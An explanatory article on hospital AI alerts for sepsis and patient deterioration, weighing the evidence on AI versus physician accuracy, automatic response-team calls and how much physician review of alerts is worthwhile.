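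That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If earlier treatment saved one newly found patient in 100 instead of one in 20, ordinary care would need to prevent only one death in about 2,500 periods to be the better use of time. If the short check wrongly dismissed eight true cases instead of four, full review would be about twice as valuable. If tired physicians also overlooked the old discharge summary during a full review, they would find no additional patients despite the extra hours.

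Some hospitals can avoid part of the dispute by sending fewer alerts. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score* estimated the effect of adding a rule that sounds an alarm for any single extreme vital sign in a 24-bed ward for older patients. Over ten days, the rule would add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false, and detect about one more true event. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the ward would spend two hours and 20 minutes to detect that one event. Its managers could decide whether that was worthwhile before any physician had to.

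Managers can count alerts, time reviews and check how many true cases clinicians had already recognised. They have a much harder time finding out what the reviews displaced, because no record shows what a physician would otherwise have done with the ten minutes.

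## The view that some decisions should not wait for a physician's check

Supporters and critics of full review disagree about how burdensome a physician's check is, but both assume that it improves the decision. A third group doubts this. They argue that if the software is right more often than the physician, requiring the physician to approve every decision may introduce more errors than it corrects.

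Suppose the software gives correct advice for 90 patients out of 100, and a physician checks all of it. The physician corrects half of the ten errors but also rejects eight of the 90 correct recommendations. The check has fixed five decisions and spoiled eight. In general, a check increases the number of correct decisions only when:

share of advice that is wrong × chance the physician corrects it > share that is right × chance the physician rejects it

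If the software is right 90% of the time, a physician who corrects half of its errors improves overall accuracy only if they reject less than about 5.6% of its correct advice. If the software is right 98% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. As the software improves, fewer physicians can increase accuracy by checking it.

The formula counts all errors equally, so a check that introduces more errors than it corrects could still help patients if it catches the most dangerous ones. The formula also doesn't justify acting without a check on a sepsis alert that is correct 30% of the time, because a physician can easily improve on that. Skipping the check would need a different justification, such as a first response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

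### GPT-4 with and without a physician

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, and chance could also explain that difference.

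The researchers then ran the same cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. But this doesn't quite show that checking spoils correct answers, because the physicians weren't checking GPT-4's finished answers. They typed their own questions, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used GPT-4 once or never, whereas the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because a blank box earned no points and a physician in a hurry is presumably more likely to leave one than a language model is.

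### Newer models and mixed teams

Later systems have beaten physicians by wider margins. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system that chooses tests step by step reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost. Those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a difficult patient.

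Comparisons like these measure AI against physicians and do not test what happens when one checks the other. Medical Economics also reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which people worked with AI. Combining the two improved results where people outperformed AI, but gave worse results than AI alone where AI outperformed people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

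In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (2025), Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real visits, a setting closer to ordinary care. AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided on treatment. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67%.

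Physicians with access to the AI's advice may not have read it before deciding, and those who never opened it were not checking it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the human step made decisions worse than it would be if every physician had read the advice. The reviewers also judged the recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes in its review of these comparisons that most other evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases. The writer of a vignette decides which facts belong in it, and so has already done much of the work of checking a history. A vignette about the woman with the new hip would probably mention her missing spleen in its first paragraph, but her hospital record might mention it only once. Goh and colleagues also excluded exceedingly rare cases, so their trial provides little evidence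 about the patients software may be most likely to get wrong.

### The dispute in JAMA

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

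According to Medical Economics, the essay gives two reasons why a physician's supervision might make things worse. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

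John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), responded to this view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The AMA had already adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously.

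This reply mostly doesn't address whether a physician should approve every diagnosis or test. A frightened patient may well need a physician in the room for other reasons. Whyte's objections to the evidence are more relevant. He said that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that others contradicted the essay's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Wired's coverage. Emanuel replied that the essay was predicting what AI would be able to do in four years.

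Among the critics, the physician Robert Wachter accepts more of the argument. He agrees that AI will often do better than physicians when it has "a curated set of facts", and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, much of which concerns who collects those facts. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms. They think a real patient would not have reduced the worst headache of their life to a "bad headache", as one layperson did. They may be right about the headache, but real patients also forget past operations and leave out drugs they take.

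Another objection is that better decisions on paper may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. The clinicians used the model as an aid, so supporters of autonomous AI could blame the human step for this result. The trial can't show whether they would be right, but it is a good reason to measure outcomes before removing the physician.

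Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who co-authored the Goh trial, would keep physicians accountable for treatment even if AI is better at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their view that somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances and answer for the result. That is a reason to keep physicians involved in treatment decisions and liable for them, but a much weaker reason to require a physician's check before repeating a blood test or sending a nurse to the bedside.

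### Choosing between the radiologist and the machine

Economists have developed a more precise version of the argument, in which a hospital gives each case either to an AI system or to a person. It comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). Professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

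Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI predictions did not on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions tended to improve accuracy when the AI was confident and reduce it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists also took slightly longer with the predictions.

The researchers traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even when both relied on the same features of the image.

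An invented case shows why these mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a radiologist sees a shadow four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The AI also predicts pneumonia, and on its own that prediction deserves a factor of four as well. A radiologist who gives the AI only half its proper weight, on a logarithmic scale, multiplies by two instead of four:

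(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 2 = 8 ÷ 9, or a probability of about 47%

If the AI responded to something the radiologist had not noticed, the correct probability is 64%, so the radiologist trusts the AI too little. But if it responded only to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the correct probability is 31%, so the radiologist trusts it too much. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first situation and do harm in the second. To do better, they would need to know what the AI had responded to, which they can't learn from a probability alone.

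The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. For example, out of 100 X-rays, the AI might decide the 40 it is most confident about, while radiologists read the other 60 without seeing its predictions. At three minutes per image, this would save radiologists two hours.

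Choosing which radiologists should get AI help is also hard. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

An X-ray is easier to assign in this way than a ward patient, because reading it is a single task with a clear end and a radiologist can do it without having seen the AI's prediction. A physician who has received a sepsis alert already knows the prediction when assessing the patient. The finding about clinical history also supports keeping physicians involved whenever they have information that the software lacks.

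### Patients the software has rarely seen

Dividing cases by confidence works only if the software reports low confidence for the patients it is likely to get wrong. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that medical AI is reliable on common illnesses but fails on rare and atypical ones that seldom appear in its training data. Their example is software trained on wrist X-rays from patients of mixed ages, which can fail when tested on children, whose bones have growth plates.

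A good average can hide such failures. Suppose that 95% of patients are typical and 5% are unusual, with the following invented accuracy rates:

| Who decides | Typical patients | Unusual patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% | 50% | 94.7% |
| Physician alone | 92% | 75% | 91.2% |
| AI for typical patients, physician for unusual ones | 97% | 75% | 95.9% |

The AI is better overall, but an unusual patient is twice as likely to get a wrong decision from it as from the physician. Sending unusual patients to the physician gives the best result, but only if something identifies them first. A sepsis score that uses only vital signs and blood tests would treat the woman without a spleen as a typical patient, and might assign high confidence to its result.

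Better software could reduce this problem. A language model that reads every note in her record might find the old operation more reliably than a tired physician would, and it could pass her case on. Toma and Yusupov's general claim is probably too strong for such systems. But their article raises another problem that better software could make worse. If AI handles the routine cases, physicians are left with the hardest ones and get less of the everyday practice that prepares them. Bainbridge's process operators had the same difficulty when they suddenly had to take control of an automated plant.

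### Calling the response team automatically

Hospitals already let software start some actions without approval from the patient's physician. A rapid response team is a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient is getting worse. Normally a ward nurse or physician decides to call the team. At the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, a computer score now triggers the call automatically.

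The score is the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning model built into Epic's hospital records software. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and recalculates every 15 minutes. During the first rollout, the group set the highest-risk category at scores of 60 or above and chose to alert the response team instead of the patient's main physician or bedside nurse, as Becker's Hospital Review reported.

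In a 2026 NEJM AI study, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues compared 23,132 high-risk patients from before and after the hospitals introduced the system. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

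Those are large changes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall in deaths came from the automatic calls. Treatments, staffing and the mix of patients may also have changed. The raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, compared with 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. Adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded.

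The alert system could also have changed who counted as high-risk. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die before the system is introduced. Afterwards, newly trained nurses record vital signs more often, so they identify another 200 patients who briefly cross the high-risk threshold, and ten of those patients die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 20.1% although no lives have been saved. There is no evidence that this happened at RWJBarnabas, but it could distort a comparison of high-risk patients alone.

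The number of extra calls is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a call, and the adjusted figures imply roughly three fewer deaths. If the extra calls explained the whole improvement, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems implausibly high. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier calls to patients who would have had a call anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls.

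An older British study has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 after two ward areas began automatically sending abnormal vital signs to a response team.

Comparing patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it gives firmer evidence, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from the alert. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this method to study the Epic score in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This supports acting on the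 score, but it cannot confirm the RWJBarnabas result, because the study counted team calls as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas was trying to increase them.

None of these studies shows that the score is more accurate than physicians' judgment, and it may not be the best score available. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals, the Epic index ranked below NEWS, a public score that a nurse can add up by hand.

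Calling the team automatically, without a physician's check, can make sense even when the score is imperfect, because the team examines the patient at the bedside before treating anyone. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, while waiting for a busy ward physician to open the alert could delay a patient's care by several hours. The same reasoning would not justify giving antibiotics automatically, because nobody can take back a dose.

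The visits take up other staff's time. If each extra call at RWJBarnabas occupied two people for half an hour, the extra calls would take about 122 staff hours per 1,000 high-risk stays, and the team would be unavailable to other patients during each call. At Duke University Hospital, the response team's charge nurse receives 8.7 automatic notifications a day, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The first 3,966 notifications concerned 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay, so many of them were repeats about a patient the team already knew.

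Some of the work of checking alerts replaces older work. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes how nurses on one hospital's emergency team spent more time searching electronic records for patients at risk before the hospital automated its alerts. They could still miss an unstable patient if nobody on the ward called them.

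## What clinicians do after an alert and what they find

How much checking a hospital should ask for depends partly on how much clinicians already do, which researchers have mostly studied by interviewing small groups of physicians and nurses about sepsis alerts. Clinicians might feel obliged to check an alert because hospital policy requires a response, they fear missing a sick patient, or they cannot tell what triggered it. In the interviews, these pressures have quite different effects.

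### When hospital policy requires a response

For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning score in Epic's records software. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, hospital policy required staff either to confirm that they had taken suitable action or to dismiss the alert and explain in a note why they had not. One of the six said that a nurse could use the screen to report that treatment had already started or that a physician knew, or to silence the alert for 15 or 30 minutes.

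None of those choices requires anyone to read the record. The physicians also saw little reason to read it again, because the alert often came after they had made up their minds. All six participants had come to ignore the score. One emergency physician said that if staff relied on the score alone, they would diagnose sepsis three to four hours later than they do themselves. Two participants described alerts that appeared shortly after clinicians had recorded sepsis and begun ordering antibiotics, and the policy still required clinicians to answer them.

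The rule led to paperwork but few reviews, at least among these six. They may not be typical, since the researchers recruited them through colleagues and personal referrals and later designed a replacement for the Epic alert. The paper also reports a "sensitivity threshold" of 13% and a false positive rate of 87% for the alert, as if the two had to add up to 100%. If the second figure means that 87% of alerts were false, the positive predictive value would be 13%, which is plausible given later tests of the model.

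Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania described something similar in interviews for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Weissman, 2022). The 15 physicians, nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all had less than ten years' experience of hospital wards. One said they had often clicked "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen and get on with something else. They meant patients they had followed for a couple of days and whose treatment they were confident about, so the click was not necessarily careless. But the hospital's records would look the same if a clinician who knew nothing about the patient had clicked the button.

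Staff may also respond to alerts they are free to ignore. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed 13 nurses and nine consultants (senior specialists) at three English hospital trusts in 2022 and 2023. At two of the trusts, a box appeared when someone opened or closed a ward patient's record. At the third, an icon only changed colour, but staff generally noticed the change and then reviewed the patient, investigated or called for help. Some thought colleagues relied on the alert too much and referred patients unnecessarily.

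The third trust also had easier software and a nurse-led emergency team on duty day and night, so its success may not be due to the icon. One of the trusts with pop-up boxes also used its alert well, after it had trained staff for years and deliberately cut the number of pop-ups. But its staff often filled in the accompanying referral form after the event, when it could no longer speed up the referral.

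### Responsibility and the fear of missing a patient

Some of the English staff were more willing to tolerate false alerts because they feared missing a patient. A nurse on one emergency team told Lazzarino and colleagues that the threshold was very low and led to inappropriate referrals, but that this was better than missing patients. An emergency consultant who used to look after six patients at a time now had to keep track of 60, and used the alerts to identify which patients were at risk. At another trust, a nurse said that senior doctors picked flagged patients out of a long waiting list, reviewed their cases and sometimes started treatment before anyone had fully assessed them.

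These clinicians were using alerts to decide which patients to look at first. That is quite different from feeling obliged to read everything about each flagged patient, which a consultant with 60 patients could not do anyway.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a US community hospital that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system for sepsis. The physicians said they remained responsible for diagnosis and treatment and would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with an alert. They called the system a "second pair of eyes" and stressed that they could gather information at the bedside that was unavailable to it. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health professionals' views, describes the same division of responsibility.

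A physician can reach an independent judgement by examining the patient for five minutes, without doing the full review of old records that some people support.

Some physicians also feared blame when Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a system in which a nurse telephones the emergency physician about flagged patients. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020), a nurse recalls that during the first calls some physicians asked whether the program had to do with lawsuits, and worried that a patient might sue if they decided against treatment and sepsis then developed. Relations improved as both sides got used to the calls. A few of the TREWS clinicians worried instead that regulators might use such systems to standardise care and push physicians into treating patients they did not think had sepsis.

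A bad experience can presumably make a clinician more careful about later alerts. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Some said clinical trial evidence, and others said seeing a patient who turned out to have sepsis after someone had thought the alert was a false alarm.

### Not knowing what triggered the alert

The physicians who spoke to Zhang and colleagues mostly ignored unexplained alerts rather than checking the record for the reason. They could not understand why an obvious case of sepsis sometimes got a lower score than a less obvious one, and their clinical experience did not help them interpret the number. The software showed how much each measurement had contributed to the score, but this information was so deep in the menus that only one of the six physicians knew about it. One physician looked only at the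 colour of the score and then assessed the patient as he had for years.

An English emergency consultant briefly checked the patient's chart of observations to see which ones had triggered the alert and whether they fitted the patient's condition. This kind of targeted check is easiest when an alert depends on a few vital signs.

Users of TREWS were much less troubled by not understanding it. Most could not explain how its model differed from a simple rule, and some wrongly thought it just compared measurements with fixed thresholds. They told Henry and colleagues that knowing the logic in an individual case would not change their decision. The system marked the most important measurements with a star, but busy clinicians had little time to explore such features. They had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and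 published tests.

The difference probably has more to do with experience of the alerts than with explanations. All the TREWS users preferred it to the hospital's previous rule-based alert, which kept prompting physicians to repeat a lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis. The developers also designed TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ damage, so physicians usually had something to verify. An earlier alert might save time, but if the patient looks well, the physician has nothing to confirm it with.

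Weissman asked clinicians what they would want to see when judging an alert, and they named trends in temperature, pulse and blood tests. Those who prescribed antibiotics also wanted the patient's earlier infections and antibiotics, any cancer, and anything that weakened the immune system. The list is fairly short, but most of it comes from the patient's history. For the woman with the new hip, software that showed these items might bring up her missing spleen, if somebody had recorded the operation in a form it could find.

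### How much of the record clinicians read

The clinicians quoted in these studies felt obliged to answer the alert, to avoid missing sepsis and to make the decision themselves. None described an obligation to reread the whole record after every alert. But interviews are weak evidence of what people do, and the English study included no junior doctors, who may be more anxious about overlooking something.

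Hospitals could use audit logs, which record who opened each document and when, to measure how often physicians review a patient's full history after an alert. Researchers could compare what physicians open in the half hour before an alert with what they open in the half hour after. No published study appears to have used audit logs to measure how often this review happens, so the true rate is unknown. The logs would show that a physician opened an old discharge summary, but not whether they read as far as the relevant line, and they would not record a bedside examination.

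The nearest substitute is how many alerts clinicians formally answer. TREWS asks them to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more. At five hospitals over two years, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, according to Henry and colleagues, who say that the reported response rates for most such systems are only 6–45%. Suchi Saria, who led the TREWS research, is also the founder and chief executive of the company that sells it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts*.

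Clinicians responded more slowly than one might expect from the 89% figure. They evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. The other 27% were evaluated later or had no recorded evaluation. Recording an evaluation takes only a click, so a clinician could do it after an hour at the bedside or after a glance at the screen.

### New findings at Pennsylvania

A machine-learning system at the University of Pennsylvania predicted severe sepsis and septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. For six weeks, researchers sent a questionnaire after each alert to the patient's nurse and "provider" (the physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant in charge of treatment), asking what they had learned from the alert.

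Early results covered 247 alerts, with answers from 132 nurses and 83 providers within six hours. About 26 nurses (20%) and eight providers (10%) had identified a new clinical finding. Most respondents said the alert had not changed their view of the patient's risk of sepsis. Those who found it unhelpful complained that it was triggered by irrelevant findings or by abnormalities they already knew about.

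In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert, 2019), 30% of nurses but only 9% of providers said the alert had changed the patient's management, and 42% of nurses and 16% of providers found it helpful at six hours. A nurse may count closer monitoring or a call to the physician as a change, while a physician may be thinking of antibiotics. Most alerts seem to have added nothing for physicians who already knew the patient.

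A new finding in one review out of ten matters if the finding is serious. But the questionnaire did not cover how thorough each review was, so the other nine might include both careful reviews that found nothing and quick ones that missed something. Providers also answered for only about a third of the alerts. Those who had just found something interesting, or those who were annoyed by the alert, may have been more willing to respond.

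The system's accuracy partly explains these results. *Machine Learning to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock (2019)* reports that 29% of the system's alerts were correct (its positive predictive value) and that it detected 26% of true cases (its sensitivity). After the hospitals introduced the alerts, patients reached intensive care sooner, but deaths did not fall significantly.

### What TREWS users confirmed

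Clinicians using TREWS confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated, a fairly high rate for a sepsis alert. At that rate, they would review between two and three patients for each confirmed case. The system detected 82% of the patients whom researchers later classified as having sepsis.

Confirmation is a clinician's opinion at the time, though, and it did not always match that later classification. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts, but the later criteria counted only 5,388 of those patients as having sepsis. The criteria also counted about 2,200 patients whom clinicians had evaluated without confirming sepsis. Some of these patients may have developed sepsis only after the evaluation, and criteria that a computer applies to old records are sometimes wrong too. Still, a patient whose alert was confirmed may only have looked as if they had sepsis.

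*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that evaluating alerts promptly saves lives. The study included 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before anyone ordered antibiotics. Among those whose clinician evaluated the alert and confirmed sepsis within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the rest (a relative reduction of about 19%), after adjustment for differences between the patients.

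Faster treatment is a believable explanation, because prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier. But patients were not randomly assigned to prompt or late confirmation. In the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Such patients might do worse regardless of how clinicians responded to the alert.

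An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Of 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, 10% die, and of 1,000 with confusing symptoms, 20% die. Physicians promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Even if prompt confirmation saves nobody, 13.3% of patients with prompt confirmation die, compared with 17.5% of the others. That gap of about four percentage points is larger than the one Adams and colleagues reported.

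The adjustment should have removed some of this bias, but the data may not include factors such as the ward being two nurses short that night. The comparison also covers confirmed alerts about patients who had sepsis, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of reviewing the majority of alerts, which clinicians did not confirm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its second version

What clinicians find when they review an alert depends heavily on how often the alert is right. Many US hospitals have relied on Epic's sepsis model, first released in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). It detected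 33% of sepsis cases.

Researchers also measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 2021 study found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies of the model and got 0.65.

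The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a physician had already started treating an infection. This fits the complaints about late alerts. Epic corrected this in a second version, released in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

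*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the old version.

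Two other studies ran the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without local training at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a larger Boston hospital group (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

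| Hospitals | Study | Share of cases detected | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per true alert, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Wong and colleagues | 60% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Wong and colleagues | 60% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | Wong and colleagues | 60% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Wong and colleagues | 60% | 20% | 21 |
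| Tufts Medicine | Tuttle and colleagues | 62% | 14.5% | 25 |
| Mass General Brigham | Dutta and colleagues | 82% | 11% | not comparable |

The last two columns differ so much because the fourth counts each patient once, while the fifth counts every high score. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high for three hours can produce about a dozen high scores. The fifth column also counts a score as true only if sepsis begins within 12 hours of it at the first four health systems, or within eight hours at Tufts.

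A physician's workload depends heavily on whether "every alert" includes repeats. A physician who reviewed each patient once, after the first alert, would review between four and nine patients for each one with sepsis. Reviewing the patient again after every high score could require more than 20 reviews for each true warning, many of them of a record the physician had read an hour before.

Hospitals usually silence repeat alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is little better than guessing. They think early false alerts were silencing later ones that would have come shortly before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues found that eight hours of silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

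The second version seems to give clinicians some useful warning. In the cases it detected at the four health systems, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so a prompt review could lead to earlier treatment for some patients. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order. Physicians often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so before anyone had acted on such a suspicion, the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

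These results depend on what counts as sepsis. The same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham included 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 under the one the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care. If a physician reviews a flagged patient, finds an infection and treats it, the alert might still be correct under only one of the two definitions.

### A nurse who reads the record first

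Duke's Sepsis Watch divides the work of checking alerts between a nurse and a physician. Every hour, its model estimates how likely each emergency patient is to meet Duke's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A rapid response nurse working outside the emergency department sees the patients as coloured cards on a tablet. If a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria, the nurse reviews the patient's record and phones the senior emergency physician.

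One nurse told Sandhu that this review covered the patient's main complaint, medical history, laboratory results, vital signs and medications. The nurse relied most on the notes that emergency staff were writing. The review is the closest to a full reading of the record in any of these studies, and it is part of the nurse's job, so a physician doesn't have to fit it between other patients. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments.

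The nurse reads the record but cannot see the patient, and the physician can examine the patient but may know the history only from a short call, so neither does a full review alone. One nurse never argued with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician was the one who knew the patient. That is usually sensible, but if the nurse had found an old splenectomy and the physician had not, the patient would depend on the nurse mentioning it and the physician taking it seriously.

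The seven physicians in the study were less enthusiastic than the eight nurses. One said every call interrupted their work, and a call with no new information was even less helpful. Another noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call an hour later, although the order showed that the physician had already thought of infection. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Yet physicians said they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up message, and some watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they doubted the model.

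Having a nurse read the alert first can also delay the warning. Some nurses felt uncomfortable judging a patient who had just arrived, and waited for more results before calling the physician. If the physician was resuscitating someone else, reaching them could take another hour or two. To reduce interruptions, nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling during the change of shift.

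Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the researchers were named inventors of its model, so the study may be somewhat favourable to it. The study didn't measure how often the nurse's reading changed a physician's mind. Because of the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment, which nurses could usually see from the record.

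## What checking does to clinicians' workload

At Duke, reading the record was part of the response nurse's job. In most hospitals, someone who already has a full day's work has to do it, and may end up busier even if the software is good.

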